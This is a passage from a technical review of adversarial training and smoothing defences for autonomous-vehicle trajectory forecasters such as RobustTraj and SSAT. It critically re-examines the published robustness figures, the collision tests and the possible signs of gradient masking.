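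Differences that small can't be interpreted without repeated runs. Schumann and colleagues trained each forecaster nine times on different splits of Argoverse 2. AutoBot's results varied widely, and the ranking of two other forecasters on some metrics depended on the split.

Kira and colleagues also trained a "clean twin" of SuperVLAD, a copy with the same data and training schedule but no attacks. On one test set the twin lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy, so that part of the loss came from further training rather than from making the model robust. A similar twin of RobustTraj, trained with the artificial scenes but without attacks, would show whether those scenes reduce the clean accuracy lost to robustness.

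The loss in clean performance can also be larger on data unlike the training data. ARAFT stayed within its 5-point limit on the validation images, but lost 17 to 24 points on two test sets with unfamiliar seasons and lighting. The losses reported for RobustTraj and SSAT were all measured on test scenes from the same data sets as the training scenes. Measuring them in a city absent from the training data would show whether 3% is typical.

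## How much robustness was gained, and can the figures be trusted?

RobustTraj cut AgentFormer's error on nuScenes by about half under a 0.5-metre attack and by two thirds under a 1-metre attack. Cao and colleagues also tested it with mini-AgentFormer and Social-GAN, also on nuScenes. They attacked each trained forecaster with 20 steps of PGD and scored the closest of five forecasts. The table gives ADE under attack, in metres.

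| Forecaster | Bound | Ordinary training | Naive adversarial training | RobustTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 5.09 | 3.81 | 2.73 |
| AgentFormer | 1 m | 8.57 | 6.81 | 2.86 |
| mini-AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 6.86 | 5.44 | 3.69 |
| mini-AgentFormer | 1 m | 11.53 | 9.20 | 3.82 |
| Social-GAN | 0.5 m | 10.52 | 8.34 | 5.20 |
| Social-GAN | 1 m | 20.15 | 14.63 | 6.94 |

Each figure includes error that the forecaster would make without an attack. Subtracting this clean error shows that a half-metre attack adds 3.23 metres to AgentFormer's ADE after ordinary training, 1.29 after naive adversarial training and 0.82 after RobustTraj. A 1-metre attack adds 6.71, 4.25 and 0.91 metres respectively. Naive training therefore removes 60% of the added error at half a metre and RobustTraj removes 75%, but the gap is much wider at 1 metre, where they remove 37% and 86%. The case for RobustTraj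 over naive training thus depends heavily on the 1-metre results, which are also harder to explain.

AgentFormer's other scores under attack improve too, but not equally.

| Measure | Bound | Ordinary training | Naive adversarial training | RobustTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDE | 0.5 m | 9.42 m | 7.11 m | 5.22 m |
| FDE | 1 m | 14.41 m | 10.76 m | 5.48 m |
| Miss rate | 0.5 m | 66% | 51% | 46% |
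| Miss rate | 1 m | 88% | 69% | 51% |
| Off-road rate | 0.5 m | 16% | 13% | 5% |
| Off-road rate | 1 m | 30% | 22% | 7% |

The off-road rate almost returns to its clean value of 4%, but under a half-metre attack all five forecasts still miss in 46% of cases, compared with 29% on clean histories. Naive training does nearly as well on miss rate. RobustTraj seems to prevent the wildest forecasts more reliably than errors of a few metres.

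### The headline percentages

The abstract's claim of a 46% improvement on altered histories matches the table, since 2.73 is 46% less than 5.09, but the comparison is with a forecaster that has no defence. The improvement over naive adversarial training is 28%.

Two other percentages do not match the main table. Cao and colleagues say that RobustTraj is 45% more robust than the best earlier defence at the 1-metre bound. In their table, that defence, which combines smoothing with adversarial examples in the training data, has an ADE of 6.62 metres, and RobustTraj's 2.86 metres is a 57% improvement. The abstract gives the improvement over existing defences as 21%, but the table shows 34% at half a metre and 57% at 1 metre. The same two defences differ by 21% under the milder attack that Zhang's team designed, so the abstract's figure may come from that experiment. Both published figures are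 lower than the gains in the table, so they look like mistakes, perhaps from an earlier draft, rather than exaggeration.

### Ten collisions

A prediction error matters on the road only if it changes what the vehicle does, so Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples candidate paths along the road and uses model predictive control (MPC) to drive. An MPC planner works out the best controls for the next few seconds, carries out the first of them, then recalculates. In the example that opens the paper, an attacker's altered path makes the forecaster mispredict the movement of a second car, which is turning right. The automated vehicle speeds up when it should slow down, and hits the second car.

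Because the planner keeps recalculating, one bad forecast may not cause a crash. The attack has to mislead a series of forecasts, so it maximises the sum of the errors over consecutive frames:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{t=-L_p}^{0} \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(X_{adv}(t),\, Y(t)\big)$$

Here X_adv(t) is the altered history at frame t, and L_p sets how many frames the attack covers. These histories overlap: with four points per history, a position is first the latest point, then half a second later the second latest, and so on. So the attacker can't choose a new perturbation for every forecast, which makes this attack harder than raising the errors in the table.

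With a 1-metre bound, the vehicle collided in ten cases when AgentFormer had ordinary training, and in none of those ten after RobustTraj training. The paper's introduction describes this as a 100% reduction in serious accidents. The paper also illustrates one case in which the combined earlier defence still led to a collision.

The ten cases show that forecast errors of this kind can cause crashes and that better forecasts can prevent them. They can't give an accident rate, because the paper does not report how many scenes the attack failed in. The selection also favours RobustTraj. If the ten are the cases in which the ordinary forecaster led to a crash, RobustTraj could not do worse, and any new crashes in other scenes would not be counted. Even if the ten were a random sample of dangerous scenes, zero crashes in ten would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence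 level.

It's also unclear whether the attack was recomputed against the RobustTraj forecaster. If the vehicle faced the same altered paths as before, the test shows only that perturbations designed for one forecaster fail against another. A fairer comparison would compute a separate attack on each forecaster in the same randomly chosen scenes and count all the crashes.

The other cars in the test follow their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle does. A real driver might brake when the vehicle pulls out, so some of the ten crashes might not happen on a real road. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the other cars are replayed but consider the test meaningful, because the planner had fewer accidents when it could react than when it had to commit to a plan.

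### The same attack in training and testing

The main text describes the test attack only as 20-step PGD. But Cao and colleagues chose 20 steps from a plot of how the deterministic attack converges, so they almost certainly tested with that attack, using more steps than in training. Testing with a longer version of the training attack is common practice, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster is robust to altered histories in general or only to those this attack finds.

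The reported figures may overstate AgentFormer's robustness. Its clean ADE of 1.86 metres exactly matches the figure Yuan and colleagues published for the model with its separately trained sampler, so the five scored forecasts probably come from that sampler. The deterministic attack, as written, uses the mean of the prior and bypasses the sampler. A perturbation that has little effect at the mean might still push all five of the sampler's latent vectors towards the wrong manoeuvre. An adaptive attack would compute its gradients through the sampler and try to raise the error of all five forecasts.

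Cao and colleagues criticise earlier defences as weak against adaptive attacks and say that adversarial training can resist such attacks, but they don't report an attack designed specifically to defeat RobustTraj. They take their adaptive step size from a 2020 paper by Croce and Hein, which recommends testing image classifiers with an ensemble of different attacks, including one that uses no gradients. They don't use the rest of the ensemble to evaluate RobustTraj.

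### Twice the bound, almost the same error

Doubling the bound raises AgentFormer's error under attack from 5.09 to 8.57 metres after ordinary training, but only from 2.73 to 2.86 metres after RobustTraj. Mini-AgentFormer's error also rises by just 0.13 metres. Athalye and colleagues list it as one of their five warning signs of gradient masking when a larger bound does little extra damage.

A less worrying explanation is that the two figures come from two networks. RobustTraj's clean error differs slightly between the bounds (1.91 and 1.95 metres), which suggests that each bound had its own training run. A network trained on 1-metre perturbations should be more robust to them than one trained only on half-metre ones. Separate networks would also explain why Social-GAN's final error under attack falls from 8.97 to 8.89 metres as the bound doubles. For a single network, the true worst-case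 error cannot fall, because the 1-metre bound also allows every half-metre perturbation.

Separate training can't be the whole explanation, because naive adversarial training apparently also had a separate run at each bound, and AgentFormer's error still rose from 3.81 to 6.81 metres. In the mini-AgentFormer ablation, the error rose by about half a metre between the bounds until Cao and colleagues added the clean loss, which cut the rise to 0.12 metres. It's strange that the clean loss, which involves no attack, did the most to remove the effect of a stronger attack, though clean data may well anchor the training.

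Even an undefended model can have a flat curve. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended Trajectron++ on the rounD roundabout data. Its ADE was 0.12 metres on clean histories, 4.99 metres under an attack bounded at 25 centimetres and 6.34 metres at a bound of 1 metre. Quadrupling the bound added only 27% to the error, because the smallest attack had already done most of the damage. On a driving-simulator data set, the same model's error more than tripled between those two bounds. RobustTraj's curve is flat at a low error, so this kind of saturation doesn't explain it.

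PGD can be compared with a crude attack that slides the car's whole history 1 metre to the left. If a forecast is already too far to the left at every step, and the forecaster measures everything from the last recorded position, the forecast slides too and its error grows by 1 metre at every step. The full PGD attack added only 0.91 metres to AgentFormer's ADE after RobustTraj. At the half-metre bound, it added 0.25 metres to Social-GAN's, half of what sliding the history could add to a single forecast. This doesn't prove that PGD failed, because sliding the set may bring another of the five forecasts closer to the truth, and AgentFormer's map may reveal that the car is out of place. But the comparison takes almost no computation, and a forecaster that did worse under sliding than under PGD would have a serious problem.

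### What five forecasts can hide

Best-of-five scoring is another possible explanation, and a calculation shows how large its effect could be. Two cars drive along a straight road, the slower at 10 metres per second and the faster at 12.67, with the faster car 2 metres ahead at the last recorded moment. An attacker who can move each point by up to 1 metre can make their histories identical. For the slower car, the attacker moves the oldest point back 1 metre and the latest point forward 1 metre, and shifts the two points in between proportionately. The attacker reverses these shifts for the faster car. Both histories then show a car in the same place, travelling at 11.33 metres per second.

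The forecaster must produce the same output for both cars, although they are on average 10.67 metres apart over the next six seconds. If it makes a single forecast, the two errors add up to at least 10.67 metres, so they average at least 5.33 metres. No training method can do better unless the map or the surrounding traffic reveals the speed. At the half-metre bound, the minimum average error is 2.67 metres by the same argument.

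With five forecasts, the minimum error almost disappears. The forecaster can space them evenly between the two cars, which keeps the ADE for any car in that range to at most 1.07 metres. RobustTraj's 2.86 metres is well above this, so a forecaster could achieve it without gradient masking. But a forecaster that did so this way would have learned to spread its forecasts over a range of speeds, and the planner would still have no way to tell which of the five was right. Cao and colleagues don't report how far apart the forecasts are.

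The calculation also suggests a test of the deterministic attack. If most cars have counterparts like the pair above, a successful 1-metre attack should raise the average ADE of the single forecast it targets to around 5 metres or more. The average over a real data set could be somewhat lower, because nearly stationary cars have no slower counterpart, but an error of about 2 or 3 metres would still suggest that the attack had missed much more harmful perturbations. The attack already computes this error, so reporting it would take no extra work.

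### Checks that would reveal gradient masking

Several standard checks could separate real robustness from a failed search. The paper reports one of them.

| Check | Sign of a failed search | Reported for RobustTraj? |
|---|---|---|
| More PGD steps | The error keeps rising after 20 steps | Yes, it levels off at about 20 |
| Random restarts | The worst of many starting points does far more damage than one | No |
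| Gradients averaged over sampled latent variables | They do more damage than gradients at the mean | No |
| Search without gradients | It does more damage than PGD | No |
| Perturbations from another forecaster | They do more damage than the forecaster's own | No |
| Bounds far above 1 metre | The error stays low | No |

The check on the number of steps is the weakest of these because a search that has stopped at a minor peak also levels off, and more steps won't move it. Restarts help because different starting points can lead to different peaks.

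Searching without gradients takes a lot of computation for images, which have thousands of pixels, but a car's history here has only eight coordinates. If each coordinate moves by the full bound in either direction, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so an attacker who alters one car could try them all with 256 forecasts per scene. For a linear forecaster with a single output, one of these combinations is always the worst case. For a neural network, the worst case may lie elsewhere within the bound, but if any of the 256 caused a larger error than PGD, the published robust error would be too low.

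Transferred perturbations are just as easy to test. Schumann and colleagues describe attacks on forecasters as remarkably transferable between models with similar training data. Cao and colleagues already had perturbations that defeat an ordinary AgentFormer, and could have tried them on the RobustTraj version. They did run the attack by Zhang's team, which did less damage than PGD. This is expected if the PGD attack is sound, but Zhang's attack has physical limits that weaken it in any case.

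An attack with a very large bound on how far it can move the recorded points should defeat any forecaster. If an attacker may move every point by up to 10 metres along each axis, the last recorded position can be up to 14 metres from the real one, and forecasts that start there will be badly wrong. An error that stayed near 3 metres would mean the attack wasn't working. The largest bound in the RobustTraj experiments is 1 metre.

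### Noise and a weak baseline

None of the results has an error bar, but runs that should have been equivalent differed by up to 0.10 metres in clean error. The advantage over naive training on AgentFormer is much larger, 1.08 metres at the smaller bound and 3.95 at the larger, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The 0.13-metre rise between the bounds is close to the size of those differences, so with a few more training runs it might turn out to be zero, or several times as large.

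Social-GAN shows the largest reduction, from 20.15 to 6.94 metres, but it is a poor model to draw conclusions from. Its clean ADE is 4.80 metres and its clean FDE is only 5.52, whereas AgentFormer's FDE is about twice its ADE, as expected when errors grow steadily with time. If Social-GAN's error grew steadily from the first step to the last, it would already be about 4 metres after half a second. This estimate is rough because the two scores can come from different forecasts, but it suggests that the model adapted badly to car data. The experiment shows that the method can run on a cGAN, but gives little evidence of how much a competent cGAN would gain.

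### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have independently replicated RobustTraj's figures. The project page by Cao and colleagues has an entry for code, but later work has mostly pursued other directions. The SSAT experiments by Jiao and colleagues support the general claim that adversarial training helps forecasting models, but they used different models and data, so they don't test RobustTraj's figures.

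In 2026, Schumann and colleagues called systematic defences for forecasters "largely unexplored", although RobustTraj and SSAT had been published years earlier. Their tables compare smoothed forecasters with undefended ones but include no adversarially trained ones. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who attacked forecasters in 2022) warn that heuristic defences often fail against more sophisticated, targeted attacks, and give this as a reason to seek mathematical guarantees instead. This is a general warning, not a finding about RobustTraj.

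The STEP platform of Schumann and colleagues already provides much of what a replication needs. It includes AgentFormer, nuScenes and attacks on positions and on a car's controls, and users can add their own. Social-GAN is not built in. STEP alters the data before training begins, but adversarial training needs new perturbations at every training step, so the inner maximisation would have to go into AgentFormer's own training code. The deterministic attack, the 256-combination search and the sliding test could all run as attacks on the trained model.

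## Does training against one attack protect against others?

An adversarially trained forecaster has learned from the perturbations that one attack found. A hostile driver may want to cause a different error, or may be able to drive only some of the altered paths. Protection against one attack should extend to another in two cases. If attack A can use every history that attack B can use, B's true worst case is no worse than A's. And the average error in one direction, sideways or along the road, never exceeds the ADE, because it measures only one component of the distance, so a forecaster with a low worst-case ADE also has low directional errors. But training only lowers the error under perturbations that a short search finds, so experiments are needed to show how much protection carries over in practice.

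### How SSAT divides the latent vector

Jiao and colleagues designed SSAT partly to improve protection against attacks not used in training. It begins with LaneGCN's feature extractor, which slides a filter along each sequence of past positions (a one-dimensional convolution). A graph neural network adds information about lanes and nearby road users. An encoder then compresses these features into the latent vector, which has separate parts for manoeuvre, time headway and everything else, and a decoder turns the vector into a future path.

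The longitudinal part, the time headway, follows a log-normal distribution. In the 2022 preprint, Jiao and colleagues estimate its parameters from Argoverse 1 as μ = 0.0682 and σ = 0.647, which gives a median of about 1.1 seconds and puts 95% of headways between 0.3 and 3.8 seconds. The lateral part assigns a probability to each of the three manoeuvres, with lane changes counted as left or right, and the remainder is Gaussian.

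SSAT uses an adversarial autoencoder, which shapes the latent vector with discriminators instead of a KL term. This makes it easier to impose distributions of different kinds. Each part has its own discriminator Dᵢ, which learns to tell samples sᵢ of the desired distribution from the encoder's outputs Gᵢ(x), while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable:

$$\max_{D_i}\; \log D_i(s_i) + \log\big(1 - D_i(G_i(x))\big), \qquad \min_{G}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log\big(1 - D_i(G_i(x))\big)$$

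As in a GAN, "adversarial" refers here to the discriminators.

A scene has a headway label only if the car visibly interacts with one in front, and a manoeuvre label only if the driver's intention is clear over a long enough period. The semi-supervised loss compares these labels, g, with the latent values z that the encoder computes from the altered history:

$$\mathcal{L}_{semi} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_{lat,i}\,\log z_{lat,i} \;+\; (g_{lon} - z_{lon})^2$$

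After ordinary training on clean data, SSAT processes each scene as follows:

1. PGD alters the history of one car by up to 1 metre. All other cars keep their recorded histories.
2. The forecaster computes a latent vector and a future path from the altered history.
3. If the forecast error is below a threshold, the attack has failed and training skips the scene.
4. Otherwise, the weights change to lower the forecast error, the discriminator-based losses and the semi-supervised loss. The semi-supervised loss gets a higher weight if the attack has changed the most probable manoeuvre.

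The higher weight makes the network correct the manoeuvre first, then the exact path. The paper doesn't state the threshold or that weight, but the code is public.

SSAT has a latent vector, but its published algorithm computes that vector directly from the history, with no mention of random sampling. The tables also appear to report scores for one forecast per scene. The results therefore show how a structured latent vector affects robustness, but they provide little evidence about the difficulties that sampling causes.

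### Training on one attack and testing on another

Jiao and colleagues used three attacks. One maximises ADE and can push the forecast in any direction, while the lateral attack pushes it to the right and the longitudinal attack pushes it forward. At each time step t, the directional error is

$$D_t = (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^{\top} r_t$$

where r_t is a vector of length 1 that points across or along the true path. The table gives errors in metres on Argoverse 1. Its last three columns use different measures (ADE, lateral error and longitudinal error), so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

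| Attack in training | Method | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LaneGCN | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| None | LaneGCN with autoencoder | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| ADE | Standard | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| ADE | SSAT without labels | 3.48 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| ADE | SSAT | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Lateral | Standard | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Lateral | SSAT without labels | 4.11 | 0.69 | 2.54 |
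| Lateral | SSAT | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Longitudinal | Standard | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Longitudinal | SSAT without labels | 3.40 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Longitudinal | SSAT | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

Training against any of the three attacks gave some protection against the other two. SSAT had a lower error than standard adversarial training in all six cases where the training and test attacks differed. The gap was largest when the model was trained on the ADE attack and tested on the longitudinal one, with an error of 2.66 metres for standard adversarial training and 1.45 metres for SSAT. It was smallest, at 0.05 metres, when those two attacks were swapped.

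The choice of training attack also mattered a great deal. Standard training on the longitudinal attack beat standard training on the ADE attack in every column, even under the ADE attack itself (3.33 metres versus 3.76). When both methods trained on the longitudinal attack, SSAT's advantage was only 0.05 to 0.34 metres. Much of the 2.66-metre error therefore comes from a poor choice of training attack. Perhaps the longitudinal attack is better for training because it always pushes in the same direction, while an ADE attack can change direction during its search.

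Directional errors are signed, and these attacks push in only one direction, so a forecaster could also do well by erring in the opposite direction. In the longitudinal test, for example, predicting paths that are slightly too short would offset the forward push. The ADE results are more convincing because that attack can also push backward. Testing with leftward and backward attacks would expose such a bias in the other two columns.

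### What the labels contribute

SSAT without labels keeps the three-part latent vector and its discriminators but drops the semi-supervised loss. In the example above, it lowered the error from 2.66 to 1.49 metres, and adding the labels lowered it by only another 0.04 metres. Adding the labels lowered the error in all nine cases in the table, by 0.01 to 0.24 metres. Without them, the method beat standard training in six of the nine.

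Unsurprisingly, the headway label adds little protection against longitudinal attacks, since headway doesn't determine speed. A car has a headway of 2 seconds whether it is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car, or at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind.

The autoencoder gave protection only in combination with adversarial training. Before adversarial training, its error under the ADE attack was almost the same as LaneGCN's, and its directional errors were slightly higher. Jiao and colleagues suggest that dividing the latent vector separates the effects of different attacks, and that compressing the features filters out noise. Testing an autoencoder of the same size with an undivided Gaussian latent vector would distinguish these explanations, but they don't report such a test.

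In the preprint, Jiao and colleagues report that a lateral attack made the forecaster misidentify the manoeuvre in 8.5% of cases before adversarial training. The rate fell to 1.2% after training on either the ADE or the lateral attack, and to 2.8% after training on the longitudinal one. Yet SSAT trained on the longitudinal attack had the lowest lateral error in the table. So a forecaster can have a smaller average error in metres and still misidentify more manoeuvres, which may matter more to a planner.

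Mixup reduces this protection. For SSAT trained on the ADE attack, it raised the error under the longitudinal attack from 1.45 to 2.08 metres.

Under longitudinal attacks, SSAT also had a lower average error than standard adversarial training on the other two data sets. The errors were 1.44 metres versus 1.89 on Argoverse 2, and 1.26 versus 3.05 on ApolloScape. However, these averages include models trained on the same attack used in the test, so they don't separately measure protection against new attacks.

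All three attacks also use the same search method and 1-metre limit, and differ only in the error they are designed to cause. A harder test changes the kind of path the attacker can take.

### Training on paths a car could drive

The attack in *AdvDO* (2022) changes a car's acceleration and steering, so it produces only drivable histories. The recorded data has two positions per second, which is too few to estimate acceleration well, so Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a finely spaced, drivable path through the recorded points. The attack starts its search from this path, and it penalizes near-collisions and movements beyond a car's physical limits.

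The resulting paths look fairly ordinary. Five licensed drivers judged 50 of them and on average thought that 2.2 broke traffic rules. The paths can still cause crashes. In 150 simulated scenes with a planner that recalculated every half second, the attack led to 7 collisions when the planner used model predictive control and 12 when it followed fixed rules.

Cao and colleagues also trained AgentFormer against this attack and, separately, against the attack by Zhang's team. They call this training a preliminary defence, and it apparently used none of RobustTraj's additional losses.

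| Training | ADE, Zhang's attack (m) | ADE, AdvDO attack (m) | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, Zhang's attack | Miss rate, AdvDO attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.34 | 3.39 | 28.2% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| Against Zhang's attack | 2.72 | 2.81 | 37.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| Against the AdvDO attack | 2.42 | 2.54 | 35.1% | 36.8% | 36.4% |

Training on AdvDO's paths lowered ADE under the same attack by 0.85 metres, or 25%. This removed 0.85 of the 1.56 metres of error that the attack had added, which matches the paper's figure of a 54% increase in robustness. But under Zhang's attack, the trained forecaster did slightly worse than an undefended one. Training on Zhang's attack gave worse results still, raising the error even under that attack, from 2.34 to 2.72 metres.

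The forecaster trained on AdvDO's paths is much less sensitive to Zhang's attack than the ordinary forecaster, even though it was not trained on that attack. The attack adds 6.1 percentage points to the ordinary forecaster's miss rate, but only 1.7 points to the trained forecaster's. However, the trained forecaster's clean miss rate is 6.9 points higher, so it still misses more often under Zhang's attack.

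Cao and colleagues suggest that Zhang's attack is poor training material because its paths are unrealistic. This could explain why training on it gives less protection against AdvDO and also hurts clean accuracy more, raising the miss rate by 9.6 points. The attack is also weaker, which could explain the lower protection but doesn't easily explain the greater loss of clean accuracy.

### RobustTraj under a constrained attack

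RobustTraj trains on the idealised attack, but Cao and colleagues also tested it against Zhang's attack, which has physical limits. The table gives best-of-5 ADE in metres.

| Forecaster | Bound | Ordinary training | Naive adversarial training | RobustTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 2.62 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| AgentFormer | 1 m | 3.34 | 3.52 | 2.21 |
| mini-AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 3.24 | 3.38 | 2.50 |
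| mini-AgentFormer | 1 m | 4.61 | 4.46 | 2.51 |
| Social-GAN | 0.5 m | 6.45 | 6.99 | 5.01 |
| Social-GAN | 1 m | 8.08 | 8.66 | 5.49 |

With a 1-metre bound, RobustTraj lowered AgentFormer's error from 3.34 to 2.21 metres, a reduction of 34%. The reduction was larger under the idealised attack, at 67%, because that attack had done more damage to begin with.

Naive adversarial training was worse than no defence in five of the six rows, for the same reason as in the *AdvDO* experiment. At the 1-metre bound, it cut the error that the attack adds to AgentFormer from 1.48 to 0.96 metres but raised the clean error by 0.70 metres. RobustTraj cut the added error to 0.26 metres and raised the clean error by only 0.09 metres. Against a moderate attack, a low clean error matters about as much as resistance to the attack. A defence that works well against the strongest idealised attack can therefore be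 a poor choice against attacks limited to physically possible driving.

Training against the idealised attack should protect against Zhang's attack better than the other way round. Training only on drivable paths does not guarantee protection against a manipulated sensor, which can report positions that no car could reach in time.

Neither paper reports how RobustTraj performs under AdvDO's attack. That attack has a softer limit on distance, so it may use some histories outside RobustTraj's training bound. Combining AdvDO's paths with RobustTraj's losses would show whether a model trained on realistic data can also have a low clean error.

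### Attacks that conceal a real change of path

The attacks described so far alter only the past trajectory, so the recorded future may no longer fit it. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) point out that this mismatch can defeat the deception. Suppose a driver intends to turn left but wants the automated vehicle to expect otherwise. If the altered approach leaves the driver's car unable to turn left, the forecast of "no left turn" is correct and the deception has failed. Their attack therefore alters the past and the future together, and requires that the car can still complete its original manoeuvre.

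They tested it on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. The history and the forecast each covered only 1.2 seconds, and the alterations could be at most 0.9 metres. The table gives the results for attacks that maximise ADE, averaged over 100 sampled futures.

| Attack | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Moving positions freely | 4.05 | 53 |
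| Zhang's attack | 3.07 | 49 |
| Changing acceleration and curvature | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| The same, with limits on the future path | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The two strongest attacks require accelerations of about five times gravity, so no car could carry them out. The realistic attack with limits on the future only doubled the clean error. It is weaker partly because it changes the histories less. The largest displacement in each history averaged 0.15 metres with the limits on the future and 0.84 metres without them. Against this kind of attacker, plain adversarial training might lose more accuracy than it saves.

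Schumann and colleagues also propose an attack with a more dangerous goal, which they call a false negative collision. The hostile car follows a path that leads to a collision, but the attack chooses the car's history so that the forecast stays close to the original, harmless one. The automated vehicle then has no reason to brake until it is too late.

Adversarial training could make a forecaster more vulnerable to this attack. RobustTraj trains the network to disregard small changes in the history, but those changes may be the only sign that a car is about to leave its recorded path. A forecaster that has learned to ignore them would be more likely to miss the departure. The experiments don't test this, because they include no adversarially trained forecaster.

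### Attacks without gradients, and altered maps

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the forecaster's parameters and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. An attempt might count as successful if the forecast moved at least 2 metres sideways, enough to suggest a lane change. The attack searches for the smallest alteration that succeeds, whereas PGD searches for the alteration, within a fixed bound, that causes the largest error.

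The attack was tested on the forecasters Trajectron++ and GRIP++, using 100 scenes each from nuScenes and ApolloScape and at most 1,000 queries per scene. In 41% to 81% of cases, it used a drivable path to produce a false manoeuvre. When it aimed to raise error in general, average displacement error (ADE) rose to 1.9 to 4.2 times its value without the attack.

Li and colleagues didn't test any defended forecaster either, but their attack could provide the gradient-free check that RobustTraj still lacks. If RobustTraj's robustness is real, an attacker should need a much larger alteration to cause a given error in it than in an ordinary AgentFormer.

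The experiments with RobustTraj, AdvDO and SSAT don't test altered maps either, because they change only positions or movements. A correct map seems to offer some protection. On nuScenes, giving Trajectron++ a map lowered the success rate of Li and colleagues' attack from 78% to 41%. Cao and colleagues found in *AdvDO* that AgentFormer's ADE under attack was 3.39 metres with a map and 3.81 metres without one.

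Adversarial training may strengthen this dependence on the map. If the history is unreliable in training and the map is always right, the network can reduce its training error by relying more on the map. It could then make larger errors than an ordinary forecaster when the map is wrong, whether because an attacker changed it or because roadworks moved a lane. Shifting the map's lanes by a metre and comparing the two forecasters' errors would test this without new training.

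## How does adversarial training compare with smoothing and certified defences?

Adversarial training changes a forecaster's weights so that altered histories harm its forecasts less. Other defences don't change the training objective, but either filter the alteration out of the history or average the forecasts from many noisy copies of the history. Averaging can also provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness, which adversarial training cannot.

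### Filtering the history and detecting attacks

Zhang and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the paths from their attack changed acceleration far more often than normal ones. Their smoothing defence replaces each recorded position with a weighted average of nearby positions, which removes these fluctuations. In train-time smoothing, the forecaster both trains and runs on smoothed histories. Test-time smoothing adds the filter to an already trained forecaster, which avoids retraining but gives it histories unlike its training data. On ApolloScape, test-time smoothing lowered the error under attack by 13% and raised the error on clean histories by 28%. Train-time smoothing combined with randomly perturbed training data lowered the error under attack by 26% and raised the error on clean histories by 11%.

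Using a detector to smooth only suspicious histories can limit the damage to clean ones. The team's best detector flags a history if the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. It caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal histories. If one history in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it caught. But a false alarm only causes unnecessary smoothing, and the error on clean histories rose by 6% with the detector, compared with 28% without it.

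Cao and colleagues later tested these defences on AgentFormer. The table gives best-of-5 ADE in metres, with two values for clean error where it differs between the half-metre and 1-metre experiments.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 0.5 m | PGD, 1 m | Zhang's attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Train-time smoothing | 2.11, 2.13 | 4.19 | 6.79 | – |
| Test-time smoothing | 2.40, 2.41 | 4.43 | 7.44 | – |
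| Augmentation and train-time smoothing | 2.17, 2.13 | 4.14 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Detection and test-time smoothing | 2.08, 2.03 | 4.45 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91, 1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

Smoothing lowered the error under PGD by 11% to 23%, and RobustTraj was better in every column. The defences made almost no difference to AgentFormer under the attack Zhang's team designed them for. The short histories may be part of the reason, since a nuScenes history has only four points to average over, compared with six in ApolloScape.

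### How an attacker gets past a filter

Suppose an attacker shifts four positions alternately by +0.5 and −0.5 metres. A filter that gives each point a weight of one half and its two neighbours a quarter each cancels the shifts at the two middle points. But the attacker can instead increase the shift steadily from −0.5 metres at the oldest point to +0.5 at the latest. Each middle shift then equals the average of its neighbours, so the filter leaves it unchanged. These shifts also add no acceleration, so a detector that checks acceleration would not flag them.

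This ramp adds 0.67 metres per second to the car's apparent sideways speed over the 1.5 seconds between the first and last positions. A forecaster that extends the motion for six seconds puts the car 4.5 metres off its line, which is more than the width of a lane. Without a filter, the attacker could concentrate the shift in the last two points and push the same forecast 12.5 metres off. The filter therefore reduces the error, but the attacker can still cause the forecaster to predict a false lane change.

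Zhang's team tested their differentiable filter against an adaptive attack that computed gradients through it, and the ApolloScape percentages above already reflect this. Cao and colleagues don't say whether their attack computed gradients through the filter. If it didn't, an attack that did would further raise the smoothing defences' errors and widen RobustTraj's lead.

Zhang's team rejected adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and is too specific to the attacker's goal. The SSAT experiments weaken the second objection, since training against one goal gave some protection against the others.

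Filters are also commonly used against ordinary sensor noise, which, unlike an attack, isn't chosen to maximise error. In *NATRA* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues train a network to remove this noise from histories and treat attacks as a separate problem. Retraining can work better than filtering here too. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026), retraining two forecasters on noisy data helped more against very strong noise than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's true position.

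### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the history instead of removing wobbles from it. The smoothed forecaster g is the average output of the original forecaster f over noisy copies of the history:

$$g(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In practice, smoothing averages the outputs of the model f over N noisy copies of the input. If f has a sharp bend or jump that an attacker could exploit with a small perturbation, averaging over nearby inputs makes the change more gradual.

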